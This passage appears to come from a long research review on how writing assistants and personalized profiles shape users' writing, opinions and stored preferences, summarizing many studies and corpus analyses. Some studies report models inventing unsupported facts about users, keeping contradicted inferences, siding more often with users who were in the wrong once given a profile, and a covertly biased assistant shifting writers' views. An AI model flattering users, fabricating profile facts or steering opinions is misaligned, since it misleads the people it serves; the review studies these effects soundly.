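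A small model, FLAN-T5 Base, made little use of the histories. The judges chose its versions 23.5% of the time with the original histories, and rewriting those histories barely changed how much its output overlapped with the human tweets. A model that learns better from someone's past writing can lose more when that writing is no longer in their own words.

The experiment is more extreme than a normal year with an assistant. Claude rewrote every tweet, whereas 60% of recent emails were co-written in the mailbox example, and it was told to erase personal traits that an assistant would try to keep. The rewrite also removed content, reducing the share of histories with cultural references from 62% to 2.8%. The judges may have responded to the loss of these references as much as to the change in style. Some of Claude's later tweets were still casual, including one that ended in "lol", so a loss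 of informality can't be the whole explanation.

No user approved or corrected the rewritten tweets either, and there was only one round. Researchers could estimate the effect of ordinary co-writing by repeating the experiment with light edits that keep every fact, applied to a fifth, half or all of each history. Arefin and Hammad showed that a check of meaning can miss this kind of damage, since the judges decided that 94.8% of the rewritten histories had kept the meaning of the originals.

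### Invented facts about the user

A written profile can be wrong about a person's life and tastes as well as their style. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 fictional users and set them six tasks, such as choosing a birthday gift or describing the user's apartment. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, sorted the models' 143,616 claims about the users by how well the three facts supported them. In a sample of 400 claims, its judgment of whether a claim went too far matched a human's 95% of the time.

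Depending on the model, 35% to 49% of claims went beyond the evidence. A typical one was that a software engineer lives in a modern, minimalist apartment. The share was 27% for gifts and 58% for apartments, which the models could hardly describe without making something up. The tasks therefore encouraged invention. When Sun and colleagues instead asked the models what they could infer from the facts, the judge found fault with fewer than 5% of the answers.

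Drafting an email is more like the writing tasks than the direct question. Suppose the assistant adds "as you know, I always ask for written confirmation" to the project manager's reply to the supplier, and the manager leaves it in because it sounds plausible. The sentence is then saved in the Sent folder as the manager's own statement, and it can be used as direct evidence in the next profile update. Nobody has measured how often this happens with real mailboxes.

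Sun and colleagues ran a small pilot on how such claims build up. Models kept a memory of two fictional users over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5's memory grew from about 19 inferred attributes per user to 125, and the five models with the fastest-growing memories deleted only 0.4% to 5% of their entries from one round to the next. GPT-5.5 concluded that one user had an "urban professional lifestyle" and kept the entry even after the user described visiting a big city for the first time. The instructions told the models to preserve earlier entries, so the pilot probably overstates the growth. It is more informative about corrections. No model withdrew an inference in response to a later message that contradicted it.

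Models' self-checks for unsupported claims are little help in choosing between models. Qwen3-8B classified 13% of its claims as unsupported, while the judge counted 49%, the highest rate of any model. The self-checks were better at showing which of a single model's responses contained the most unsupported claims.

### How a saved mistake shapes the next draft

Once an entry is in the profile, it can strongly influence the model's answers. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested 13 models with and without a user profile. For questions that invited advice, the researchers listed the options that would be useful to each user. The models mentioned 71% to 87% of these options without a profile and 34% to 53% with one. With a profile, the models were leaving out suggestions that suited the user, whereas personalization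 is supposed to leave out what the user doesn't need.

The models also agreed with users more. In a test based on posts by people who were clearly in the wrong, Gemini 2.5 Flash sided with the user 67.5% of the time without a profile and about 20 percentage points more often with one. In another experiment, Wang, Wu and colleagues reversed the preference stated in the profile, and 94.8% of the responses switched sides. They chose questions that tend to provoke agreement, so the figure would be lower for everyday requests. The result still suggests that a model will follow a false entry about as readily as a true one.

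*Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how weak evidence can gradually overturn a correct entry in a user's profile. In the paper's system, CORE, the profile holds a probability for each possible preference. New evidence multiplies each probability by exp(*g*Δ), where Δ is how strongly the evidence supports that preference and *g*, between 0 and 1, controls how much the profile may change. The system then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If *g* is always 1, repeated weak evidence for the same preference eventually outweighs any starting probabilities.

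The Sent folder can supply such pushes. Suppose the project manager's profile gives a 90% probability that the manager prefers short refusals and 10% that they prefer long ones, and the assistant sometimes drafts a long one. Assume that people who prefer long refusals accept 90% of these drafts, and that people who prefer short ones still accept 75% because the drafts are good enough. Each acceptance then multiplies the odds in favor of "long" by 0.9/0.75, or 1.2. After 12 acceptances the two preferences are about equally likely, and after 24 the profile gives a probability of about 90% that the manager prefers long refusals.

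Rejections should prevent this. If the manager prefers short refusals, they will reject about four drafts for every 12 they accept, and each rejection multiplies the odds of "long" by 0.1/0.25, or 0.4. Counting all 16 reactions would raise the probability of "short" from 90% to about 97.5%. An assistant that learns only from the Sent folder has no record of the four rejected drafts, so it estimates the probability at 50%. As the probability of "long" rises, the assistant writes more long refusals, and the manager's acceptances raise that probability further. This example is not from the paper.

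CORE is designed to avoid such errors by determining whether each piece of evidence should change the profile, be held until clarified, or be ignored. Zhang, Li and colleagues tested it in simulated conversations that first establish a preference and then introduce ambiguous or conflicting remarks. When the evidence was contradictory and unresolved, CORE still wrote it into the profile 11.6% of the time, 9.3 percentage points less than the strongest alternative. The tests used a small model with three billion parameters and took the preferences from prepared lists.

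CORE made more of these errors (20.9%) when the pressure came before the user had clearly expressed any preference. A person who starts using an assistant with an empty mailbox is in a similar position, because the assistant has no text they wrote without help to compare with the first drafts they accept.

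## Controlled experiments with people who write with an assistant

The extent to which training on the assistant's first drafts would misrepresent a user's preferences depends on how much the user edits them before accepting them. Researchers can measure these changes by keeping the draft, the edits and a sample of the same person's unaided writing. Their experiments cover only the user's half of a retraining round, because the assistant isn't then trained on the accepted text.

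### Why assisted essays became more alike

For *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) hired 38 freelance writers, who wrote 300 short argumentative essays on ten topics. In each session, a writer wrote one essay alone, one with GPT-3, and one with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on human feedback. When working with a model, writers could press Tab to see five possible continuations. They accepted one about 70% of the times they asked for suggestions, and the models contributed about a third of the characters in the assisted essays.

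Padmakumar and He scored each essay by its average similarity to the others on the same topic. For the essays' main points, the average score was 0.154 when people wrote alone, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. Only the InstructGPT increase, about 8%, was statistically significant. The phrase "keep up with the news" appeared 14 times in the InstructGPT essays and 6 times in the unaided ones.

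Keystroke logs recorded whether the writer or the model produced each word. The phrases people typed themselves were as varied with an assistant as without one, and the main points they wrote themselves were no more alike with InstructGPT than with GPT-3. The extra similarity among essays written with InstructGPT came from the model's text. An assistant trained only on what these writers typed would therefore have avoided most of that similarity. If it had been trained on the finished essays instead, a third of its training text would have come from a model.

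Both models are now obsolete, and participants spent about 15 minutes on each essay. Padmakumar and He caution that people's own contributions might change if they used an assistant repeatedly.

### Editing a draft to sound like oneself

In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can put their own style back into an AI-written draft. The 81 participants each chose six kinds of personal writing from a list that included wedding vows and apology letters. They wrote some of these alone, working from a list of details. For the others, OpenAI's o4-mini turned their details into a draft of about 150 words, which they edited for at least two minutes to match their own style.

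Baumler and colleagues measured similarity with LUAR, the style embedding used in PersonalBench. They report differences as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages.

| Comparison | Result | Size (*g*) |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the writer's unaided text, before and after editing | Higher after editing | 0.55 |
| Similarity to model text, before and after editing | Lower after editing | 0.41 |
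| Edited text compared with model text and with the writer's unaided text | Closer to model text | 1.43 |
| Similarity between different people's texts, edited and unaided | Edited texts more alike | 1.42 |

The edits moved each text more toward the writer's own style than toward other participants' styles, so people weren't just making the drafts sound human. Some switched to British spelling or added religious language, and one replaced "an amazing spirit, one whose generosity knew no bounds" with "an amazing man". Unusual punctuation and apparent typing errors also made texts more like the writer's own. An assistant that corrects these would remove some of its best evidence about the user.

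The unedited parts were much the same for everyone. Each person's edited text resembled other people's edited texts more than it resembled what that person wrote unaided. Personal models trained on such texts would learn each user's corrections, but also the many features of the original drafts that all the users left in place.

These figures may overstate the gap. Participants did different tasks alone and with the assistant, so a eulogy might be compared with an apology, and each person's unaided style was measured from only two texts. The details were also invented, and nobody was going to receive the letters.

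Participants didn't seem to notice the gap. They rated their edited texts as just as representative of their style as the texts they had written alone (a difference of 0.01 standard deviations). Their ratings of edited texts and drafts correlated only weakly with measured similarity, at about 0.24. When asked how they would like to write in future when style matters, 58 of the 81 chose to edit a model's draft, 20 to write alone and 3 to use drafts unedited.

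Baumler and colleagues suggest that writers may have missed some traces of the model, or that the embedding may count features that writers don't consider part of their style. If writers missed the traces, a personal model trained on the edited texts would misrepresent them without their knowledge. If the features don't matter to them, users might be content with their personal models, but those models would still become more alike.

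### What an accepted draft says about its user

Suppose a draft differs from a user's style in 20 ways, and the user notices and corrects 8 of them. The assistant learns from these edits, so the next draft contains only the 12 differences the user didn't notice, and the user sends it unchanged. Every draft is now accepted, so the assistant has no more edits to learn from, and each acceptance counts as evidence that the user likes the remaining 12 differences. The numbers are invented, but Baumler's participants were satisfied with text that still had measurable traces of the model, so a real assistant could also stop correcting itself while its drafts still differ from the user's style.

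People also accept text that they know doesn't sound like them. For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write alone and let the other 55 use GPT-4o mini however they liked. In the second group, 28 people generated less than 40% of their text with the model, or none, and the other 27 relied on it heavily.

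The heavy users rated their essays as less creative and less in their own voice than people who wrote alone rated theirs, but they were about as satisfied with the result. Light users' ratings and essay content were similar to those of people who wrote alone. But participants chose how much to use the model, so heavy users may have cared less about the essay to begin with.

A system that treats acceptance as approval would wrongly record both groups' texts as the users' own style. Baumler's participants overlooked the difference from their own style or thought it unimportant, while the heavy users were willing to tolerate it. Asking users whether a text sounds like them would have revealed the mismatch only for the heavy users.

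### More confident opinions

In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) studied what other people infer about a writer from text the writer has accepted. In their main study, 1,501 adults in the United Kingdom each gave their opinions on three political proposals by rating their agreement, listing their reasons and writing a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then wrote another paragraph based on the rating, the reasons or the person's own paragraph. The participants edited this version until it reflected their opinion.

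Participants made edits only 23% of the time, and most edits were minor. They preferred the AI paragraph to their own in 63% of cases and preferred their own in 16%. In about half of the cases where they preferred the AI paragraph, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own did.

A separate group of 10,017 readers rated the paragraphs without being told that AI was involved. The main analysis left out AI paragraphs that the writers liked less than their own, so it describes text people might plausibly have sent. The writers also said how acceptable they would find different changes.

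| Readers' impression | Change with AI help, in points out of 100 | Writers' average tolerance of such a change |
|---|---|---|
| More informative | +23.4 | 72.5 |
| Clearer | +9.5 | 80.8 |
| More relevant | +8.7 | 71.7 |
| More extreme in opinion | +4.5 | 35.0 |

Writers also seemed more confident, by 7.8 points on average. People whose own paragraphs were at the 10th percentile for confidence gained 18.3 points, while those at the 90th gained 2.6. Readers' impressions of the writers became more similar on 22 of the 29 measures. An assistant that built a profile from these paragraphs would probably record a hesitant person as fairly sure of their views, and could then write the next draft to match that profile.

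In a follow-up with 669 new writers, Röttger and colleagues warned some of them that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. The warning had no reliable effect on how often they edited the AI text or preferred it to their own. People might check more carefully before emailing their boss than in a paid online study, but the result suggests that telling users about a distortion may not be enough to make them correct it.

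Abdulhai and colleagues found a change in the opposite direction. A language model classified the essays, and the share that took neither side on money and happiness was 69% higher among heavy users than among people who wrote alone. The difference may come from what people told the assistant. Röttger's models received the writer's position and argued for it, but someone who asks a chatbot whether money leads to happiness without giving an opinion is likely to get a balanced answer. The less users tell an assistant their opinions, the more its default behavior determines which opinions end up in their files.

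### Asking only for a polish

One precaution is to write the text first and ask the assistant only to improve it. In Röttger's study, this roughly halved the distortion. Readers' impressions changed by an average of 10.5 points across 20 measures when the models received only a rating. When the models received the person's paragraph, the change was 6.0 points if they were asked to "improve" it and 4.8 if they were asked to "rewrite" it.

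In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories to see which features of a text survive revision by a language model. Asked to improve each story while preserving its meaning, all three models changed 13 measures of style in the same direction. On average, they cut contractions by 31% and used 67% more commas. The share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%.

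Adding a request to preserve the author's voice and emotional tone made the average change 32% smaller. The request reduced what the models added more than what they removed. The change in emotional words shrank by about 55%, but the changes in first-person pronouns and function words shrank by only 10% to 15%. Burrows's Delta, a method for identifying authors, relies on function words, so the request did least to preserve some of the best evidence of who wrote a text.

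The loss was large enough to make the rewritten stories hard to match to their originals. When the prompt did not ask the models to preserve voice, a program that compared styles matched 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites to the right original, 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's, compared with 0.3% by guessing. The original writers took no part, so the experiment shows what an assistant may offer before a user edits it, for example by restoring contractions.

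Abdulhai and colleagues compared models' revisions with people's own. They took 86 essays that students wrote and then revised in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and gave three models the first drafts and the expert feedback the students had received. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31% to 56%, whereas the students typically changed the frequency of any type of word by less than 5%. So even when a user asks only for light editing, the result may not be good evidence of their style.

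More editing by the user may not remove the differences between AI-written and human-written text. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) analyzed keystrokes from 869 sessions in which people revised human-written or AI-written summaries of computer science papers. Participants had a financial incentive to produce a version that reviewers would accept. The AI summaries started out with clearer sentences but weaker connections between them. After an average of about 300 edits per session, the differences between the two kinds of summary remained.

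These participants were revising someone else's text and weren't trying to sound like themselves. Even so, the result is a reason not to judge how much of a text belongs to the user by the number of edits, since someone can change hundreds of characters and still keep the structure of the draft.

### Suggestions based on the user's own writing

Personalized suggestions could reduce the problem, since a draft that already sounds like the user needs less correction. In *Who Owns the Text?*, Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) tested this with 176 people. Each wrote an email alone, a proposal with one-sentence suggestions from GPT-4o, and a cover letter with suggestions from the same model presented as a writing coach called Emma. Half the participants first submitted a writing sample. GPT-4o summarized each sample as five characteristics, such as tone and formality, which the system then added to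 the prompt.

The participants felt less ownership of the assisted texts than of the email, by 1.03 points for the proposal and 0.85 for the cover letter on a seven-point scale. The type of help changed along with the type of document, so some of this drop could come from the tasks themselves. The effect of personalization is easier to interpret because it was assigned at random. Personalization raised ownership by 0.43 points and the share of AI text in the final document by five percentage points, from about 30%.

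The suggestions often used stock phrases such as "leverage my technical expertise and innovative mindset" when the writer hadn't submitted a sample, and often followed the writer's level of formality and rhythm when they had. The listed measures don't include how closely the suggestions matched each person's style. People who submitted a sample may also have felt more ownership partly because they had contributed something.

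Users can accept more AI text without making the next round of training worse, provided the suggestions are closer to their own style. Suppose a user's own sentences average 12 words, and generic suggestions average 18 words and make up 30% of the text. The average sentence in the text is then 13.8 words long. If personalization raises the AI share to 35%, the average stays below 13.8 as long as the suggestions average less than about 17.1 words. Even a modest improvement in style would therefore outweigh the extra AI text. If personalization only made people feel that the suggestions were theirs, the profile would become less accurate, and users would have less reason to correct it.

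In *It was 80% me, 20% AI*, Hwang, Liao and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 professional writers. Each wrote one passage with standard GPT-4 and another with a version given a sample of about 200 words of their work. Each session lasted 20 to 25 minutes. Most of the writers preferred the personalized version, and many said it helped them produce better work in the time available. Some worried that personalization would lead writers to adopt more suggestions, especially beginners who hadn't yet developed a style.

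The logs showed no significant difference in how often the writers accepted suggestions (−2 percentage points, with a standard error of 7), but the study was far too small to rule out a modest increase. Thirty readers compared passages by six of the writers with the writers' unaided work and rated how well each version preserved the writer's voice. The personalized version averaged 3.30 out of 5 and the standard one 3.37. Most of the writers felt a benefit that the readers didn't detect, although a longer sample might have produced a better imitation.

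### Opinions after biased suggestions

An assistant's suggestions can change a text without changing its writer's views. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, tested whether suggestions also change what people think. They asked 1,506 people to write a post of at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote alone. The other two received suggestions from GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to argue that social media is good in one group and bad in the other.

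When a participant paused, the assistant suggested a continuation in gray text, which the participant could accept word by word. Afterward, everyone answered a survey that included the question "Overall, would you say social media is good for society?" The suggestions influenced the opinions in the posts, as rated by 500 independent judges, and the participants' own survey answers. Because participants were randomly assigned to an assistant, existing differences in opinion are unlikely to explain the result.

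Jakesch and colleagues deliberately made the assistant's bias strong. In early trials, GPT-3 began to agree with participants who argued firmly for the other side, so the researchers inserted a second hidden instruction just before each participant's latest sentence. An ordinary assistant might help users argue for whatever they wrote first. Over many rounds, that could strengthen a casual remark in a user's files without moving the user toward any opinion the developer had chosen.

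The survey came shortly after the writing, so it can't show whether the new opinions lasted. A lasting change would be a form of preference drift. As with style, a profile based on the biased drafts would then match the user's new opinions.

AI text can also persuade people who didn't write it. In a follow-up in June 2026, Röttger and colleagues asked 7,996 people for their opinions before and after reading paragraphs from the main study. AI paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.41 points further than human ones on a 100-point scale. The advantage was 2.87 points when AI had greatly changed how the writer came across, and there was no reliable advantage when the change was slight. These readers saw other people's paragraphs, so the size of the effect could differ for an assistant's users, who read its drafts more often than anyone else.

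### Five days with a personalized chatbot

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) followed 992 people who spent 15 to 20 minutes a day for five days asking a chatbot for advice about relationships. For one group, the chatbot had no information about the user. For another, it received summaries of the user's earlier conversations, and for a third, a description of the user based on a long survey. All the personalization worked through the prompt.

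Many of the changes happened regardless of personalization. Participants felt closer to the chatbot each day, by about 0.15 points per session, and rated it as more useful and competent. These ratings rose at about the same rate in all three groups, even though participants with a personalized chatbot clearly noticed the personalization. The differences between groups were mostly in taking advice and sharing information:

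- After the first session, people with a personalized chatbot were less inclined to follow its advice. The group whose chatbot used survey answers later caught up.
- People whose chatbot remembered earlier conversations increasingly told it more about themselves. The number of personal details they shared rose by about 0.25 per session, compared with 0.16 in the group without personalization.

The second difference did not appear in participants' own reports of how much they had shared. A chatbot with a memory may therefore collect more material for its profile without users realizing that they are sharing more.

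After five days, the participants were also more accepting of people sharing intimate information with chatbots or seeking friendship from them. These changes count as preference drift, although they concern the use of AI rather than writing. Personalization didn't strengthen them, and both personalized groups ended up less accepting of asking chatbots for advice than the group without personalization.

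Akbulut and colleagues attribute the shared changes to repeated exposure. Since everyone used a chatbot, the experiment can't separate exposure from the effect of answering similar questions every day. It does show that a change in users of a personalized assistant isn't enough to establish personalization as the cause, because users of an ordinary chatbot may be changing just as much.

### Writing alone after using an assistant

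If a person's style had drifted, the change would show up in what they write after they stop using the assistant. Most of these experiments gave people little time to change.

| Experiment | Participants | Time with the assistant | Personalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padmakumar and He | 38 | About 15 minutes per essay, five assisted essays each on average | None |
| Jakesch and colleagues | 1,506 | One post | None |
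| Hwang and colleagues | 19 | Two sessions of 20–25 minutes | Writing sample, in one session |
| Zhang and colleagues | 176 | Two assisted documents | Writing sample, for half |
| Abdulhai and colleagues | 100 | One essay | None |
| Baumler and colleagues | 81 | One session | None |
| Röttger and colleagues, main study | 1,501 | Three paragraphs | None |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 992 | Five daily conversations | Survey answers or earlier conversations |

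None of these researchers retrained an assistant on a participant's text and then had the same participant use it. The memory group in Akbulut's experiment came closest, because the chatbot's summary of each participant grew from day to day. Röttger and colleagues trained models on readers' ratings, but they used the models to choose less distorted drafts for new writers.

Padmakumar and He, Baumler and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues all varied the order of the tasks, so some participants wrote alone just after working with an assistant. As a first test of style drift, researchers could compare these participants' unaided texts with those of participants who wrote alone first. If habits carry over within minutes, some of the unaided texts already contain a little of the assistant's style, and the measured differences between aided and unaided writing are slightly too small.

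However, one session may be too short to reveal a change in style. In the averaging model with α = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, a user's average sentence length rises from 12 words to 12.3 after one round with an assistant that averages 18. If a person's sentence lengths have a standard deviation of 4 words, researchers would need about 2,800 unaided sentences from before the session and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. That would take 140 people writing 20 sentences each time. Adding a comparison group to rule out other causes would raise the number to about 280 people in each group.

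If the assistant kept writing 18-word sentences, the same user would average almost 14 words per sentence after ten rounds. The change would be 6.5 times as large, and because the number of sentences needed to detect a change falls with the square of its size, the study would need about 1/42 as many. An actual study would need more text than this, since people write about different topics and respond to an assistant to different degrees. But if change builds up at anything like this rate, following a few dozen people for several months would reveal more than testing thousands for an afternoon.

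## Studies of public writing and chat logs since assistants spread

Public archives hold years of writing from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so researchers can look for slow changes without running a long experiment. But the archives rarely record who used an assistant, and many people who post today weren't posting in 2019.

### Convergence or many personal varieties

Assistants could make people write more alike or less alike. In *Language models and language change*, Trott calls the first homogenization and the second the "nova" hypothesis, in which language splits into many small varieties, each tuned to one user or one model. Trott also mentions a third possibility, polarization, in which people avoid whatever sounds like AI.

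| Expectation | Differences between people's texts | Distance from the generic style |
|---|---|---|
| Homogenization | Shrink | Shrinks |
| Nova | Grow | Grows for most people |
| Polarization | Shrink if everyone avoids the same words, otherwise may grow | Grows |

Trott expects homogenization because most people use one of a handful of models and make little effort to get varied language from them. This argument is weaker for personal assistants, because writers with fully personal ones kept almost all their differences in the averaging model.

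To find out which expectation is right, researchers would need repeated writing samples from the same people, labeled by whether the text was unaided or co-written and whether the person's assistant was shared or personal. Public archives usually have none of these labels. If only the co-written text converged, people would be sending similar drafts without having changed how they write alone. If unaided writing converged among people with a shared assistant but moved apart among people with personal ones, both expectations would be right, for different products.

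### Projecting the earlier trend

Written language was already changing before ChatGPT, so a simple comparison of averages before and after its release can mislead. Hubarava and Ineichen (2026), in *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, used an interrupted time series, which estimates the earlier trend and measures the departure from it. They analyzed the abstracts of 638,937 preprints (papers posted before peer review) in AI, statistics, quantitative biology and medicine. For each feature of the text, they fitted

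*y*ₜ = β₀ + β₁*t* + β₂*I*ₜ + β₃*T*ₜ + εₜ

where *y*ₜ is the feature's average in month *t*. *I*ₜ is 0 before November 2022 and 1 from then on, *T*ₜ counts the months since then, and εₜ is the remaining error. The earlier trend is β₁, any sudden jump is β₂, and the change in slope is β₃.

Suppose a word's rate per 100,000 words was rising by 0.1 a month before the release and rises by 0.3 a month afterward, so β₃ is 0.2. Two years after the release, the rate has risen by 7.2. The earlier trend would have added 2.4, so the departure from that trend is 4.8.

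A word that becomes fashionable and then falls out of use can leave β₃ near zero. Hubarava and Ineichen therefore also extended the earlier trend through 2023 and 2024 and averaged the monthly gap between the projected and actual figures.

In all four fields, abstracts used longer words and less deeply nested sentences than the earlier trends predicted. Their reading difficulty, measured by a standard formula, rose by an extra 0.17 to 0.55 US school grades per year, mostly because of the longer words. Relative to the trend, cautious words such as "may" became less common in AI, statistics and biology, but more common in medicine.

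Hubarava and Ineichen also tried other break dates for 20 combinations of feature and field. November 2022 gave the largest change in slope in 19 of them. This makes a coincidence less likely, but they don't attribute the change to language models, because translation software, editorial habits and the mix of authors may have changed too. They also don't claim homogenization, which a change in averages alone wouldn't show.

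### Variety in abstracts, stories and local news

In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues measured differences between texts more directly, using over 880,000 texts. In the observational part, they measured each text's complexity with five features, such as the share of different words and the distance between grammatically linked words, and calculated how much these features varied between texts each month.

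The study used a similar time-series model and also tested whether data on AI use in earlier months improved predictions of the variance based on its own past values. It estimated AI use with Binoculars, a program that flags text unusually predictable to a language model.

| Collection | Variance before ChatGPT | Immediate change | Later trend | Did earlier AI use predict variance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
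| 80,238 computer science abstracts | Falling | None detected | Fell faster | Yes, over 5 months |
| 318,490 stories on Reddit | No clear trend | None detected | Fell | Yes, over 20 months |
| 379,583 local news articles on Patch | Rising slightly | Sharp drop | Fell | No |

Variance fell in all three collections, but no single explanation fits the details well. The only sudden drop was in local news, where AI use didn't predict variance. The Reddit result relies on 20 months of history for each prediction, which is a lot to estimate from 83 months of data.

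AI use is also hard to measure reliably. In *Human-LLM Coevolution*, Geng and Trotta (2025) ran the AI-text detector Binoculars on scientific abstracts from 2018 to 2025 and found no change in the average score over time. The scores barely changed even after GPT-4o mini had revised the abstracts.

Text length could also explain some of the fall in variance. Liu (2026), in *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact*, withdrew an earlier finding that conservative Reddit users began writing more alike after ChatGPT's release. The original similarity score rose with comment length. The comments' average length fell from about 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022 and then leveled off, so their writing appeared to grow more diverse and then suddenly stop doing so.

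Liu reanalyzed all six million comments, comparing only comments of similar length. The estimated jump shrank from 0.96 standard deviations to 0.13, which is indistinguishable from zero. At least three of the five features in Sourati's score also depend on length, so a narrower range of text lengths could reduce the variance of those features even if people's styles differed as much as before. Repeating Sourati's analysis among texts of similar length would test this.

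Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026), in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, found little sign of lasting homogenization in the full text of 14,262 papers from CHI, a conference on human–computer interaction. The vocabulary within each paper became about 19% more varied between 2021–2023 and 2024–2026, on a measure that limits the effect of length. But this measure doesn't compare papers with each other, so it could rise even if they all came to use the same words.

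Kosch and colleagues' measure of shared phrasing is a better test of homogenization. In samples of 25 papers a year, the share of four-word phrases that appeared in at least two papers was between 0.37% and 0.41% in the decade before 2021. It rose to 0.45% by 2025 and fell back to 0.39% in 2026. The rise began in 2021, but the 2024 papers were the first that authors could have written with ChatGPT. They conclude that language models sped up an existing change in style rather than starting it.

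### What a model removes when it rewrites a text

In a separate experiment, Sourati and colleagues had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 scientific abstracts and 1,000 Reddit stories from before ChatGPT's release. The prompts asked for ordinary improvements, such as better grammar or clearer wording. Because the researchers had both the original and the rewrite of each text, changes in who was writing couldn't affect the result.

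Rewriting reduced the variance in complexity by 21% to 50% in the cases reported as statistically significant. The effect depended on the model and the prompt. When Llama rephrased the stories, variance fell by half, but when it corrected the grammar of the abstracts, variance rose by 23%.

Sourati and colleagues then tested whether rewriting a text hides its author's traits. They trained classifiers to predict traits such as age, personality and political affiliation from people's original texts, and applied them to rewritten versions. The average F1 score, which combines how many cases a classifier finds with how often it is right, fell by about six points out of 100.

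That is a large loss because the classifiers were only modestly better than guessing before rewriting. For personality, the score fell from 65.8 to 60.2. Guessing would score 51.4, so rewriting removed about two fifths of the advantage. For age groups, it removed about 85%. But the classifiers were trained only on original texts, and one trained on rewritten texts might use other clues.

The errors were also systematic: after GPT-3.5 rewrote the texts, the classifiers more often mislabeled the writers as older, male, Democratic or less empathetic. If an assistant inferred its users' traits from such text, it would repeat these mistakes across many profiles, making them less accurate and more alike.

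Some links between particular words and traits weakened more than others. Women's tendency to use more negative emotion words than men shrank by almost two thirds and was no longer statistically significant. Sourati and colleagues also list the link between extraversion and pronouns as lost, but its correlation only fell from 0.064 to 0.055. That small drop was enough to cross the threshold for significance, so counting lost links overstates how much the links weakened.

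*Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) measures traces of researchers' native languages in their English abstracts. These traces were weaker in abstracts written after language models became common, but having a model rewrite abstracts weakened them more than the change of era had. The paper treats the rewriting result as an upper limit on the effect of normal use, since some researchers don't use a model and others probably use one for only part of an abstract.

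### Words that rose and then fell

In 1.3 million abstracts from 2018 to 2024, Geng and Trotta found that "delve" and "intricate", two well-known signs of ChatGPT use, became much more common and then began to decline in about April 2024. "Significant", which ChatGPT also uses more than people do, kept rising, while "is" and "are", which it uses less, kept falling.

Geng and Trotta think authors began avoiding the notorious words, because the decline started soon after researchers publicized them in March and April 2024. Another group attributes the decline to GPT-4o, released in May. Geng and Trotta reply that a new model would have caused a later decline. They add that a word as ordinary as "significant" doesn't make readers suspect AI, and that fewer researchers had read the paper identifying it.

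The CHI papers show the same split over a longer period. "Delve" rose from 0.07 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then fell to 0.06 in 2026. "Underscore" rose from 0.12 to 0.83 and then to 1.23 in the same years. Several generations of models had come out by 2026, so the later figures could reflect a change in the authors, the models, or both. Researchers could test this by giving each year's models the same drafts to revise and comparing the resulting word rates with those in published papers.

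If authors did remove the words, a falling rate of "delve" doesn't mean they used assistants less. Subtler traces of the model may remain, as they did in the drafts people edited in Baumler and colleagues' study.

### New model versions and users' messages

Chat logs show the loop more directly because they contain what people type to the model. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that models learn people's beliefs, repeat them back with added confidence, and then learn from the people they influenced. This would make beliefs less diverse and eventually hard to change, even if false.

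The researchers tested part of this idea with WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations from a website that gave people access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A language model extracted the concepts in the conversations, and a clustering program arranged them in a tree that grouped specific concepts under more general ones. The main analysis used the concepts in users' messages that related to morality, politics or religion.

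Conceptual diversity measures how far apart these concepts are in the tree. For two randomly chosen concepts *u* and *v*, let *n*(*u*, *v*) be the size of the smallest branch that contains both, and let *N* be the size of the whole tree. Then

diversity = 1 − log E[*N*/*n*(*u*, *v*)] / log *N*

where E is the average over random pairs. In a tree of 10,000 concepts, diversity is 1 if every pair belongs to different main branches. If every pair shares a branch of 100 concepts, the ratio is always 100 and diversity is 0.5. Identical concepts give 0.

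Qiu and colleagues checked whether the trend bent on the dates when the website switched to a new model version. Other influences, such as a gradual change in users, should rarely produce a bend on those dates. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three switches they could test, one for GPT-4 and two for GPT-3.5.

The other results were less consistent. Over the whole period, diversity on the main measure fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures fell after updates once the analysis allowed for differences between individuals, but only two of the falls were statistically significant, and neither was on the main measure.

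Qiu and colleagues call the support partial and say they aren't sure why diversity fell at the updates. A new version can differ in abilities and tone as well as training data, and people may respond by asking it different things. The logs also record what people chose to discuss, so a narrower range of topics doesn't necessarily mean their beliefs changed.

Everyone on the website used the same models, so the test says little about personal ones. The mathematical model in the same paper gives a rough comparison. In it, people and the AI repeatedly update their estimates of an unknown number from one another, without realizing that the other side's estimate already includes their own. They settle on a false value if

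*m* λ₁λ₂ > 1

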